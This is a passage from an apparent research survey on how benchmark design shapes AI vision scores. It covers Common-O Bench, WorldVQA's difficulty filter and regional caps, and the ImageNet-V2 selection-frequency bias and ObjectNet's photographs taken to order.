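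People find the standard task much easier, though the evidence is limited. Four of the researchers answered 100 sampled questions, with at least two people answering each. They agreed 84% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure how often they were correct.

All the scores are for models from 2025 or earlier. No 2026 model seems to have a published score on Common-O Bench. A new score would not be exactly comparable with the table, because the public copy on Hugging Face's *Common-O* page has 10,426 standard questions that differ slightly from the original set. The team repaired an upload error there in March 2026. Newer models still have trouble with related tasks. In *Communicating about Space* (2026), two copies of a model each see part of a scene and have to describe it to each other. The best performer, Gemini 3 Pro, sometimes mistook an object visible in both views for two different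 objects.

### Is it reasoning that fails?

The argument for the benchmark's design depends on models recognising the objects almost without error, and they don't. Their scores of 65% to 85% are modest for yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would get half right. Some of the objects also aren't very everyday, such as a candle snuffer, a two-prong serving fork, and gold and silver versions of a jigger, the small cup that bartenders use to measure spirits. A model will fail on the jiggers if its vocabulary lacks the word.

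The exact-set rule magnifies small recognition errors. A model that judges single objects correctly 77% of the time would get all seven right only 16% of the time. GPT-4o scored 35%, more than twice that. Llama 4 Scout and the three Qwen models also scored higher than this calculation predicts for them. For these five, imperfect recognition and strict scoring could account for much of the drop from the first column to the second. The calculation is rough, since errors tend to cluster and the real task involves two pictures, which should make it harder.

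The other eight models score below the calculated figure, PerceptionLM 8B by the most, so something other than recognition also goes wrong when a second picture is added. A likely cause for four of them (the two PerceptionLM models, Llama 3.2 and LlamaV-o1) is that they were not trained on several images at once. Ross and colleagues therefore joined the two pictures into one for these models. They found that models with multi-image training scored about three times as high as those without it.

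A better control would ask about the same objects in the same pictures, once with each picture alone and once with all of them together. *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions such as whether any of several photographs contains a zebra. Every model compared did better when asked about each photograph separately, with the answers then combined, than when asked about all of them at once. Vocabulary can't explain that gap, because the objects are the same both ways. This is good evidence for the idea behind Common-O, which could easily add the same control by asking about every listed object in each picture, combining the answers, and applying the exact-set rule.

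It is less clear whether these are failures of reasoning. In *More Images, More Problems?*, Das, Bulat and colleagues (2026) suspect that the length of the input causes them. A model converts each picture into a long string of numerical units called tokens. Models counted objects across pictures more accurately when that string was made four to eight times shorter. Removing the same kind of detail from the pictures without shortening the string didn't help.

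The Common-O paper also reports results on a similar task, with three to eight COCO photographs that share exactly one kind of object. LLaVA-OneVision 7B got 71.5% right, against 2.6% on Common-O. The COCO photographs may have been in its training data, and objects had to fill at least 5% of the picture, whereas some in Common-O fill only 2%. Even so, most of a gap that large probably comes from asking for one shared object instead of the exact set of shared objects. Both tasks use everyday objects, so the choice of objects probably affects the score much less than the answer format does.

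### Guessing from the company objects keep

Ross and colleagues suggest that models rely on which objects usually appeared together in their training pictures, so a model shown a keyboard might report a mouse that isn't there. Their evidence is indirect. They used a language model to measure how similar the names of the shared objects in each question were, and accuracy tended to fall as the similarity of the most similar pair rose. The correlations were mostly between −0.3 and −0.4.

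Having similar names is different from often appearing together, however. A gold jigger and a silver jigger are easy to confuse whether or not they often appear together. The measure also tends to rise with the number of shared objects, since more objects make more pairs, and a longer list may be harder to get exactly right simply because it is longer. In one of the printed mistakes, GPT-4o chose "measuring cup" from a list that included a whisk, a grater and a knife, when the two pictures had nothing in common. It may have done so because measuring cups often appear with kitchen tools, or because it detected one in a single picture and failed to keep track of which picture it was in.

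Min and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They counted how often objects appear together in COCO, then picked photographs that contain an object's usual companions but not the object itself, such as a kitchen with no frying pan. They added photographs that an image-matching model confused with the missing object. Average accuracy on questions about whether an object was present fell from 62.4% to 51.9%. Expectation seems to mislead models, but accuracy was about as low for small or half-hidden objects (51.5%), and GPT-5 still answered 88.6% of the misleading questions correctly. The counts also reflect how COCO was collected, since its makers searched for pairs like "dog + car".

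The objects in Common-O's scenes are hard to guess from one another. One shared set consists of a plant, a candle snuffer, a pen, headphones, a ball and a coffee mug.

### Unusual objects, or unusual scenes

Putting rarer objects in the same layout would lower scores, but a wrong answer could then come from naming or from reasoning, which is the ambiguity that familiar objects were meant to remove. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) tested 37 models on recognising unusual concepts, and their scores ranged from 1.3% to 79.8% on the easier of its two levels. Tests such as WorldVQA use rare objects to measure naming itself.

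*OODBench* (2026) tests a useful middle case, unfamiliar examples of familiar things, with questions of increasing difficulty about the same pictures. On one set, Llama 3.2 11B was right 78% of the time about whether an object was present, 39% of the time about how many there were, and 22% of the time on questions that combined counting with logic. Because the pictures stay the same, a reader can see at what level of difficulty the model starts to struggle.

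A benchmark can also keep the objects ordinary and make the scene strange. *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses generated pictures such as a wooden boat in a bathroom, a black banana and a cat towering over city buildings. Five people checked the results and cut 18,000 candidates to 4,698 questions, dropping those that a model could answer without the picture. The best closed model got about 60% right, compared with 96% for people.

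Putting everyday objects in strange scenes looks like a better way to expose guesswork than adding rare objects, because the vocabulary stays easy. But some of the questions ask whether an object is counterintuitive, which depends on ideas about what is normal as well as on sight. To measure the effect of strangeness alone, a benchmark would need an ordinary version of each scene with the same questions.

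### Kitchens and workshops elsewhere

Nobody knows whether the Common-O results hold for household objects in Lagos or Hanoi. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their photographs may be biased in locations, backgrounds and objects, and argue that the rendered pictures add variety. The rendered pictures vary the floor and the camera angle, but their objects come from a ready-made catalogue. The benchmark's datasheet, a standard form for documenting datasets, includes a question about geographic coverage, but the team's answer doesn't mention geography. All the text is in English, and even a simple option like "football" means a different ball in different countries.

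Common-O's design assumes that the objects are familiar *to the model*, which could be false in another country even if the model reasons equally well there. The scoring rule would magnify the resulting drop in accuracy. If a model judges each of seven objects correctly 90% of the time in one country and 80% in another, its chance of an exact answer falls from 48% to 21%, with no change in reasoning. A team that extended Common-O to other countries would therefore need to repeat the single-picture check in each one and publish the results alongside the Common-O scores.

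### Three kinds of picture on purpose

Common-O mixes photographs and rendered pictures. Models did worse on the rendered ones, perhaps because of their odd sizes and backgrounds, but the two types differ in more than medium, which makes the results hard to interpret. *ORBIT* (Kolari, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2025) set a quota for each type of picture, with 120 photographs, 120 animated images and 120 AI-generated images. Each type covers the same 26 themes, such as kitchens, garages and zoos. Each picture has three counting questions, 1,080 in all, about the properties of objects, such as how many are mammals or could serve as transport.

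The best of 12 models got 40% right, while two people averaged 74% on a sample of 90 questions. Photographs were the hardest type, the reverse of the Common-O result. Models averaged 22.9% on them, 28.5% on AI-generated images and 33.1% on animated ones. Kolari and colleagues attribute this to clutter, which would also explain the reversal, since the photographs in Common-O are tidy. Clutter may not fully explain the low scores, because people also did worst on the photographs, at 62%, and some of those questions may be ambiguous. When a second annotator answered each question in the full set, the first two annotators agreed only 70% of the time, and a third reworded or replaced the disputed questions.

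ORBIT also separates questions that need only recognition from those that require inferring what an object is for or how it relates to others. Models averaged 29.3% on the recognition questions and 31.0% on the inference questions, which suggests that everyday scenes did not make recognition easy.

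## WorldVQA: naming things from the common to the rare

Common-O uses familiar objects so that gaps in a model's vocabulary won't affect its score. Other benchmarks test vocabulary directly, with pictures of things many models can't name.

An early example was *UOUO* ("Uncontextualized Uncommon Objects"). Pi, Wu and colleagues (2024) noted that several popular VQA benchmarks took their pictures from COCO, which could hide differences between models on less common things. To find such things, they started from Wikipedia's page on manufacturing and had GPT-4-Turbo list, for each branch of industry, 50 objects that experts would need but the public wouldn't know. They collected pictures through Google Images, cleaned them partly by hand and partly with a classifier, and cut away the backgrounds so that a model couldn't recognise a bulldozer from the building site around it.

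The models had to locate objects rather than name them. Each test picture had four objects on a blank canvas, and the model had to say which corner held, for instance, the road roller. GPT-4o was right 88% of the time when the other three objects were random and 68% when they looked similar. The small model LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 70% and 42%, where guessing would give 25%. Pi and colleagues concluded that small models know much less about the long tail.

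That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. It didn't test everyday objects in the same format, so the small models might have trailed just as far on spoons and mugs. The harder version made the objects more similar but no rarer. The list of objects also relies on a chatbot's judgment of what is uncommon, and it includes a road roller.

### How annotators chose the names

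Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, released a more direct test, *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. Each of its 3,500 questions includes a picture and asks what it shows. Answers include a chestnut shortwing (a bird), a freesia, the Cape of Good Hope, the EgyptAir logo and an iPhone 17 Pro. The questions involve no arithmetic, reading or chains of facts, so a wrong answer should mean that the model failed to recognise the thing or didn't know its name.

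Ten annotators drew the names from Moonshot's internal word lists, which the company has not described. They were instructed to choose names across a wide range of real-world prevalence rather than sample at random. The paper gives no target number for common or rare names, and no counts like those behind the LVIS bands. Zhou and colleagues write that their rules capture "the natural distribution of encyclopedic knowledge". But a deliberate spread is closer to the opposite, since a few names would recur often in a natural distribution.

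"Common" also means something different in WorldVQA than in COCO, because WorldVQA's granularity rule requires specific names. If the picture shows a Bichon Frise, the answer "dog" is wrong. Nearly every COCO label would be too vague to count, so an ordinary object can appear in WorldVQA only as a particular kind, such as a shell bag. The common end of the benchmark therefore consists of famous things, like *Swan Lake*, rather than everyday objects.

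A language model marks the answers, and it agreed with human markers on 157 of 160 sampled questions. It accepts any answer at least as specific as the reference. Its instructions give the example of accepting an answer of a tornado or a hurricane when the reference is "high winds", so a model being tested can sometimes gain by guessing at extra detail.

To avoid rewarding models for pictures they had trained on, the team discarded any picture that closely matched one in LAION or in Common Crawl, another large web collection, and often replaced it with a frame from a video. Gemini 3 Pro checked whether each picture showed enough to prove the answer. A person who hadn't seen the answer also tried each question, and the team reviewed every mismatch. Using Gemini as a checker may have raised Gemini's own score a little, if it tended to reject pictures of things it didn't recognise. There is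 no published human score to compare with the models' scores.

### The cap on Chinese names

Moonshot capped names specific to the Chinese context at 50% of any category, evidently because its word lists leaned towards China. Where a category had too few other names, the team asked GPT and Kimi to suggest more. In the finished benchmark, 36% of the names are specific to China, about twice China's share of the world's population.

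A cap on one country's share is much weaker than a set of national quotas, because it doesn't guarantee any share to Nigeria or Peru, for example. The paper doesn't break down the other 64% by country. Asking two chatbots for additional "global" names probably favoured places that are well covered in their training data.

The cap also makes the results hard to separate by region. The share of questions in Chinese is also 36%, so the team seems to have asked about Chinese things in Chinese and everything else in English. A model that does worse on the Chinese questions may know less about China or read Chinese less well. Asking some questions about each group of names in both languages would separate these two explanations.

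### A filter that limits the scores

The next step did the most to determine how high a model could score. Zhou and colleagues tested every candidate question on five unnamed leading models and discarded the questions that all five answered correctly. They sorted the rest by how many models were right: none for hard, one or two for medium, and "more than three" for easy. As printed, the rule omits questions that exactly three models answered correctly, so "more than three" is probably a slip for "three or more". They then randomly deleted some easy questions to keep the focus on rarer knowledge. The final set is 31% easy, 41% medium and 28% hard.

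These proportions largely determine the average score of the five models. If easy questions are those that three or four models got right, the five averaged 60% to 80% on easy questions, 20% to 40% on medium ones, and zero on hard ones. Weighting by the size of each tier gives an overall average between 27% and 41%. None of the five could have scored above 72%. These limits apply only to the answers the team used for sorting, since a model may answer differently when asked again, but they show how much of the result the sorting settled before anyone published a score.

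To see the effect of each step, suppose the annotators had written 10,000 questions and a model correctly answered all of the trivial ones, 75% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones.

| Stage | Trivial | Easy | Medium | Hard | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidate questions | 6,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 78.6% |
| Trivial questions dropped | 0 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 46.5% |
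| Easy questions thinned | 0 | 900 | 1,200 | 800 | 35.7% |

The model knows the same names throughout. Its score falls by more than half because the filter removes questions it can answer.

No model scored above 50% when WorldVQA came out, but the benchmark includes only questions that at least one of five leading models had already got wrong. A score of 47% therefore doesn't mean that a model recognises 47% of the visual world, or even of the names the annotators first collected. Moonshot and the press both emphasised the low scores, and The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent* treated them as a failure at basic recognition.

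The filter also makes models look more overconfident. Zhou and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and Gemini 3 Pro gave 95 or more in over 85% of cases, although it got fewer than half the questions right. It looks badly overconfident on these questions, but the gap between its confidence and its accuracy would have been smaller on the full pool of candidates, because the filter removed the questions that all five models answered correctly.

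Questions that every model answers correctly cost money to run and don't help rank the models, so it makes sense to filter them out. The 16 models tested on WorldVQA scored between 12% and 47%, while strong detectors now score close together near the top of COCO. But the filter can also hide a new model's failures. If the model couldn't recognise things that all five original models recognised, it would lose no points, because those questions are gone.

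Moonshot could fix most of this by publishing the trivial questions and the number of candidate questions in each tier before filtering. Anyone could then weight the tiers by their original sizes, as in the formula for strata, to estimate a model's accuracy on the whole pool. Moonshot could still use the filtered set to rank models.

### What the models scored

Gemini 3 Pro got 47.4% right and Moonshot's own Kimi K2.5 got 46.3%. With 3,000 questions, a gap that small could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 followed at about 37%, and GPT-5.2 scored 28.0%.

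Zhou and colleagues also report an F-score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions a model chose to answer, so a wrong guess lowers the score more than declining to answer. The table gives F-scores by category for five models. The question counts come from *WorldVQA*, part of the documentation for EvalScope, a software toolkit for testing models.

| Category | Questions | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL 235B |
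|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations and architecture | 512 | 44.7 | 46.8 | 36.5 | 33.8 | 24.8 |
| Entertainment | 511 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 29.0 | 34.2 | 15.5 |
| Culture and crafts | 506 | 47.2 | 43.0 | 34.1 | 32.6 | 22.9 |
| Objects and products | 437 | 48.1 | 44.7 | 39.6 | 39.6 | 26.1 |
| Nature | 326 | 45.1 | 40.6 | 32.5 | 37.1 | 26.1 |
| Vehicles | 306 | 45.1 | 47.4 | 43.5 | 39.9 | 28.8 |
| Brands and logos | 260 | 52.4 | 52.6 | 47.6 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
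| Sports | 142 | 59.4 | 64.8 | 54.9 | 54.2 | 26.1 |
| All eight | 3,000 | 47.5 | 46.8 | 37.5 | 36.9 | 23.5 |

Zhou and colleagues identify nature and culture as the weak categories and call models "pop-culture savvy", but their figures only partly support this. Entertainment, which covers films and video games, was the lowest category for 10 of the 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-VL. Seed-1.5, a ByteDance model, did better on nature than on any other category except sports. The high sports scores come from only 142 questions, so each could easily be several points off.

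Some of the models' weakness on nature questions comes from the granularity rule. Zhou and colleagues observe that models often gave generic answers like "flower". For a picture of a freesia, that answer is true, but the benchmark marks it wrong, just as it would the wrong species. A model that is cautious about naming species therefore scores no better than one that makes them up. If the benchmark recorded how specific each true answer was, readers could tell the two apart.

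The sizes of the categories affect the ranking too. Claude Opus 4.5 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.6 points overall, but it is nearly nine points ahead on brands and about five behind on entertainment. If those two categories swapped sizes, its lead would roughly triple.

The ninth category, notable people, made up 14% of the original benchmark but doesn't count towards the overall scores. Closed models often refuse to identify people for privacy reasons, so a low score wouldn't measure their knowledge. Kimi K2.5 scored 50.9 on the category and Qwen3-VL 235B 26.2. Moonshot AI later removed these 500 questions from the public download, citing copyright in the *WorldVQA* dataset card.

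How often a model declines to answer also affects its overall accuracy. GPT-5.1 declined 16.3% of the questions and GPT-5.2 only 5.4%. Their accuracy on the questions they answered was almost the same, at 29.3% and 29.5%. GPT-5.2's lead in overall accuracy, 28.0% to 24.5%, therefore comes almost entirely from answering more questions.

### Newer scores, and a forced-answer version

The top score passed 50% within five months. ByteDance Seed, ByteDance's AI research group, announced its Seed2.1 models on 23 June 2026 in *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026). The results table there gives 53.0% for the larger model, Seed2.1 Pro, and 48.6% for the smaller one, compared with 44.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 35.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 34.6% for GPT-5.5.

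Gemini 3.1 Pro's 44.3% is three points below the score Moonshot measured for its predecessor. The newer model may have got worse at naming things, or the two companies may have run the test differently. Comparisons between different companies' tables are unreliable for gaps of this size.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) has since reported scores on a variant called WorldVQA ForceAnswer. The name suggests that models must answer every question, although Moonshot gives no definition. In the launch table, Claude Fable 5 scores 56.7%, Kimi K3 51.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 41.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 39.1% and GPT-5.5 38.5%. GPT-5.5 is the only model in both companies' tables, and it scored about four points higher on the forced version. Guessing would raise scores, but so could other differences in setup. Kimi K3's 51.0% and Seed2.1 Pro's 53.0% are therefore not directly comparable.

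### Rare on the web, or rare in life

Zhou and colleagues wanted evidence that their hard questions were hard because the names were rare, not because the pictures were unclear. They used each name's frequency in MetaCLIP's list of search phrases as a stand-in for real-world prevalence. The trivial and easy names clustered among the most frequent phrases, while the medium and hard ones were spread further towards the rare end. They present this evidence as curves fitted for each category, without a correlation coefficient.

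The pattern fits an earlier finding by Parashar and colleagues that accuracy on ImageNet rises with how often a class appears in web captions. This is expected, because the models learned from the web. The five test models' results determined which names counted as hard, and those models do best on what web captions mention most. The check therefore supports the claim that models fail on names that were rare in their training data, but it doesn't show that people seldom encounter those things.

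The two kinds of frequency differ most obviously for things that are common in one place or line of work. Someone in Cairo sees the EgyptAir logo all the time, and a florist handles freesias every week. Shanhua Temple, one of the answers in the Chinese part of the benchmark, may be far better known in China than its share of web captions suggests. Word counts are also misleading for *Your Name*, a Japanese film in the benchmark, because its English title is a phrase that appears on many unrelated web pages.

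Brands and people fit the pattern less well. Zhou and colleagues note that names in these categories tend to be more frequent than in others at the same level of difficulty, which they attribute to dense web coverage. If models miss some brands that appear often on the web, those questions must be hard for some reason other than rarity, perhaps that many logos look alike.

Moonshot AI's *Introducing WorldVQA* describes the data as explicitly separated into common and rare knowledge, but the public files don't seem to include this separation. The sample question that EvalScope prints, about a Greek Hound, has labels for category, language and difficulty (medium), but none for prevalence. Anyone who wants a model's accuracy on common names has to use the difficulty tiers, which reflect what five models happened to know.

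Whether web frequency is the right measure depends on what the benchmark is for. It is a good guide for predicting which names a model will lack, but a poor guide to how often users will need those names. Measuring that need requires a different sampling frame. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) describes one for text in LPFQA, a test built from questions on professional forums and in expert communities. Forums are biased too, since some professions post far more than others, but their questions come from people who needed the answers. The visual equivalent would be the pictures people submit when they want to know what something is.

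### Missing names and names that models fail to recall

Zhou and colleagues call it an open question whether naming ability goes with good performance on more complex tasks. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) offers some evidence that it does. The study examined four models that reason at length before answering. It used ViQuAE, a benchmark whose questions ask for a fact about something that only the picture identifies, such as when "this tower" was built. A model has to recognise the tower and then recall the date.

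Of the models' wrong answers, 76.3% came from misidentifying the thing in the picture. When the researchers replaced the picture with the name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly, which suggests that supplying the name would fix about 65% of all the errors. The models had learned the facts but couldn't connect them to the picture. This is a stronger reason to test naming than anything in the WorldVQA paper. However, all four models were fairly small (the largest had about 30 billion parameters), and another language model classified the errors.

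The study also suggests that models sometimes fail to name things whose names they have learned. Min and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, so it must have had the knowledge. In a failed attempt, they inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning just before its first wrong guess. Compared with inserting nothing, a sentence pointing out a telling detail, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in paintings, raised accuracy by 13.3 points, while a general description of the picture raised it by 2.1.

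They then trained two small models to look for such details, excluding any picture of something that appears in the test sets. On the English questions in WorldVQA, the smaller model improved from 17.5% to 19.0% and the larger from 20.5% to 22.3%. In one example, a model had mistaken the Dead Sea for the Sea of Galilee before the training because of its shape. Afterward, it picked out the evaporation ponds at the southern end and answered correctly.

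These gains can't come from newly memorised names, so the models already had some knowledge they weren't using. But the gains are small, and ordinary training on correct answers accounts for up to half of them. The models still missed about four questions in five. Zhou and colleagues are probably right that most failures on WorldVQA come from names the models never properly learned.

The choice of photograph also seems to matter. Min and colleagues found an identifying detail in only 30% of the WorldVQA pictures they tested. Before training, the smaller model got 25.9% of those right and 13.9% of the others. Some of that gap may arise because the things in the first group are more famous, since a detail counted only if another model could name the thing from a description of the detail. Still, a lake is harder to identify from an angle that hides its evaporation ponds.

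### Memory and looking things up

Zhou and colleagues built WorldVQA to measure "what the model memorizes", so it rewards memorised names by design. This is a problem if people treat the score as a measure of how well a model sees. A model could describe a chestnut shortwing's colouring and size accurately enough for anyone to find it in a field guide, and would still score zero. Another could score well after training on a large set of captioned bird photographs, without getting any better at handling pictures it hasn't learned names for.

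Models may also fail to recall a memorised name when the question or picture changes. *Worldwide LiveVQA* (2026) found that training models on new visual knowledge improved their recall, but that they often failed to recall it when the question was reworded or the picture was rotated or flipped. WorldVQA asks each question once, with one picture. Adding a rotated copy and a rephrased question for a few hundred items would be a simple way to measure how much a model's score depends on the exact wording and the picture's orientation.

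A model with a search tool doesn't need to remember every name. StepFun, another Chinese developer, promotes visual search in *Step 3.7 Flash* as a way to recognise rare things. For a shopping assistant with an internet connection, accuracy with search matters more than accuracy from memory, and ranking models by memory alone may put the wrong one first. But accuracy with search is uneven too. Among the 15 models in the LiveVQA tests, those with search were right nearly twice as often in English as in other languages.

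Memory still matters when a device is offline or has to answer at once. It also affects whether a model searches, because a model that is 95% sure of a wrong name is unlikely to look it up. A test of rare names is therefore worth running, but Moonshot should change its reporting to put scores from memory and scores with search in separate columns. It should also show accuracy on widely known names beside accuracy on obscure ones, since a developer may reasonably care about only one of them.

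## ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet: which photographs of an object are chosen

Choosing different photographs of the same classes can change every model's score. ImageNet-V2 (2019) uses ImageNet's 1,000 classes with new photographs from the same website, and models scored about 12 points lower on it than on ImageNet. ObjectNet (2019) shares 113 classes with ImageNet, but its photographs come from people who posed objects at home, following instructions. On those classes, models scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet.

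### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

By 2019 researchers had been comparing models on the same 50,000 ImageNet test images for years, so a high score might partly reflect tuning to those particular images. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They searched Flickr, as the ImageNet team had, and considered only photographs uploaded in a similar period. They then showed workers on Mechanical Turk 48 candidate photographs at a time for a single class, along with a definition, and asked them to select those that contained the object, even if it was partly hidden or surrounded by clutter.

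At least ten workers saw each photograph, and the share of them who selected it is its *selection frequency*. Recht and colleagues also included some of the original ImageNet images in the tasks, and measured an average selection frequency of 0.71 for the old test set.

They then drew three test sets of ten photographs per class from one pool of candidates, and removed wrongly labelled images by hand. The table shows how average accuracy changed from the original test set. Accuracy is the share of images for which the model's best guess matches the label.

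| Rule for choosing the photographs | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images' selection frequencies, class by class | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take only photographs at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The three sets have the same classes and come from the same website, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between the first and the last. This is about the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks tested, excluding AlexNet (the 2012 network that popularised the approach) and small models built to match it. Researchers who report a score on "ImageNet-V2" normally mean the first set.

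### Chance, tuning or harder photographs

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the 12-point drop. Chance was too weak, since a test of 10,000 images has a margin of error of about one point. Tuning to the old test set should have hurt the newest models most, because their designers had the most earlier results to build on. The opposite happened. Across the models, accuracy on the new set followed a straight line,

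new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

so each point gained on the old test set brought slightly more than a point on the new one. The ranking hardly changed either. ResNet-152, a widely used network, was 21st on both. That left the third explanation, that the new photographs were harder.

They also offered a simple model of how harder photographs could lower every score and leave the ranking alone. Suppose every photograph has a difficulty and every model has a skill s. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy is

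Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A harder test set has a larger μ, which subtracts the same amount from every model's value inside the brackets.

Real scores fit this well. ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, which corresponds to a shift of 0.34 inside the brackets. The same shift predicts new scores of 72.8% for the model that scored best on the old test set, 42.9% for AlexNet and 23.4% for a method that predates neural networks. Their actual scores were 72.2%, 44.0% and 24.1%. Recht and colleagues warn that their theoretical model is only an illustration, and it doesn't explain what made the photographs harder. They suggest small objects, photographic filters and unusual poses as possible causes.

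### How noisy votes spoil the matching

Photographs matched on selection frequency were still harder for models, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching itself explained most of the difference. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of what share of workers would select a photograph, and the errors don't cancel out when the two groups of photographs being matched differ to begin with.

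A small invented example shows why. Suppose there are only two kinds of photograph, clear ones that 90% of all workers would select and doubtful ones that 50% would. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their images, so suppose 800 of every 1,000 are clear, compared with 300 of every 1,000 in the unfiltered Flickr pool. Ten workers vote on each photograph, and the researchers match photographs that got exactly seven votes. By chance, 5.7% of clear photographs and 11.7% of doubtful ones get seven.

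| Photographs with seven votes out of ten | Clear | Doubtful | Average share of votes in a fresh ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1,000 ImageNet images | 46 | 23 | 76% |
| From 1,000 Flickr candidates | 17 | 82 | 57% |

Although both groups have a measured selection frequency of 0.7, two-thirds of the ImageNet group are clear photographs that happened to lose a few votes, while most of the Flickr group are doubtful ones that happened to gain a few. A new test set built this way would be harder than the old one, and no one could tell this from the votes already collected.

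Engstrom and colleagues calculate the size of the effect for a simplified case in which selection frequencies in the Flickr pool follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. ImageNet's frequencies follow a similar curve shifted upwards. With n workers per photograph, the matched set is a mixture in which a share n / (n + α + β) resembles ImageNet and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. If α and β are both 2, the share resembling ImageNet is 71% with ten workers and 91% with forty.

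Engstrom and colleagues tested the idea by asking 40 workers about each photograph, admitting only workers with a good record. On average, 85.2% of workers selected each original image and 80.7% selected each ImageNet-V2 image, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Better workers probably explain why both figures rose, but they can't easily explain why the order reversed, since nobody told the workers which dataset each photograph came from. The original votes also show the bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the ten votes per photograph, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noisier votes increase the bias.

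To estimate how models would have scored with proper matching, they reweighted ImageNet-V2 to give it the original's selection frequencies. With the 40 raw votes, the accuracy drop shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7. After they corrected for the noise that remains even in 40 votes, it shrank to 3.6, give or take 1.5. So differences in selection frequency account for about 8 of the 11.7 points.

Several things could explain the remaining 3.6 points. Some workers select images more readily than others regardless of the image, and the correction doesn't account for the noise this adds. The original images had also passed two rounds of voting, years apart, while the new ones had passed only the second, and workers' standards may have changed between rounds. Models may also have been tuned to the old test set. After the correction, the slope of the line relating new accuracy to old is 1.01 ± 0.09,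 so the newest models no longer clearly lose less accuracy than older ones on the new photographs. This weakens Recht and colleagues' case against tuning.

The correction explains the drop, but the drop is still real. Both groups of researchers agree that a photograph selected by 60% of workers usually does show the object, and that models still do worse on it than on one that every worker selects. This is the important finding for benchmark makers. The rule for how many workers must agree, which most readers of a score never see, can affect the score more than several years of model improvements.

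### Several objects, one label

Some of the difficulty comes from the labels. Each ImageNet image has one label, usually the search term used to find it, even if the photograph shows a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a phone. A model that answers "keyboard" when the label is "mouse" is marked wrong. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) argues that ImageNet-V2 has more images with several valid labels than the original, and that they cause a substantial part of the drop in accuracy. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes a relabelling in which 24% of ImageNet-V2 images had two valid labels and another 24% had more than two.

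This explanation probably overlaps with the one about selection frequency, because a worker looking for a computer mouse is more likely to pass over a photo of a crowded desk than a close-up of the mouse. The shares of the drop attributed to each therefore can't be added together.

Other labels are plainly wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the original 50,000 test images and found about 12% of the labels incorrect. For the newer test sets they made a rougher estimate, using the images on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, gave the same answer. That answer contradicted the label on 11.2% of those images in ImageNet-V2 and 9.0% in ObjectNet. On the relabelled ImageNet, with the same classes in each comparison, the two models were jointly wrong about 5% of the time. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to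 bad labels, which they put at no fewer than 436 images in each of the newer sets.

They call this a lower bound, but it assumes that the two models are both wrong about the same photograph no more often in the new set than in the old. This may well happen more often with harder photographs, so the estimate could be too high.

Wrong labels are also concentrated among the images that look hardest. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used one group of models to pick out the ImageNet-V2 images they failed on, then tested 36 other models, which scored 72% on the whole set, 23% on the images picked out, and 45% on the subset of those whose labels had been verified. A difficulty filter like WorldVQA's is therefore likely to collect labelling mistakes along with hard photographs.

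### Photographs taken to order

Both versions of ImageNet consist of pictures that people chose to put online, which rarely show things like a chair lying on its side in a bathroom. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) hired Mechanical Turk workers to photograph their own belongings according to random instructions. They wanted to test how well models recognize an object when the background, the object's position and the camera angle give no hint of what it is.

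The team started with 420 common household objects. They dropped 55 for being hard to move, unsafe, private or confusing to workers (few people agreed on what an armband is), and another 52 because too few people owned one. That left 313 classes, from air fresheners to Ziploc bags. A worker saw ten names on a phone and chose an object they had at home. The app described the object in words but showed no example, so as not to steer people towards a typical one. It then named a room, and an animated box showed how to turn the object and from where to photograph it. The box stayed on the camera screen while the worker lined up the shot.

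ObjectNet's app asked workers to photograph objects in a room, from a camera angle and at a rotation chosen at random from four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom and washroom), three angles and 50 rotations. It offered rarer objects more often, so that each class ended up with about 160 photographs. Nearly 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 pictures, and the team kept 50,000. Many of the rejected pictures were photographs of a screen, taken by people who didn't have the object. The team told checkers to reject only clear violations, so that photographs people find hard would stay in. ImageNet's makers, by contrast, had kept only images that a convincing majority of workers selected.

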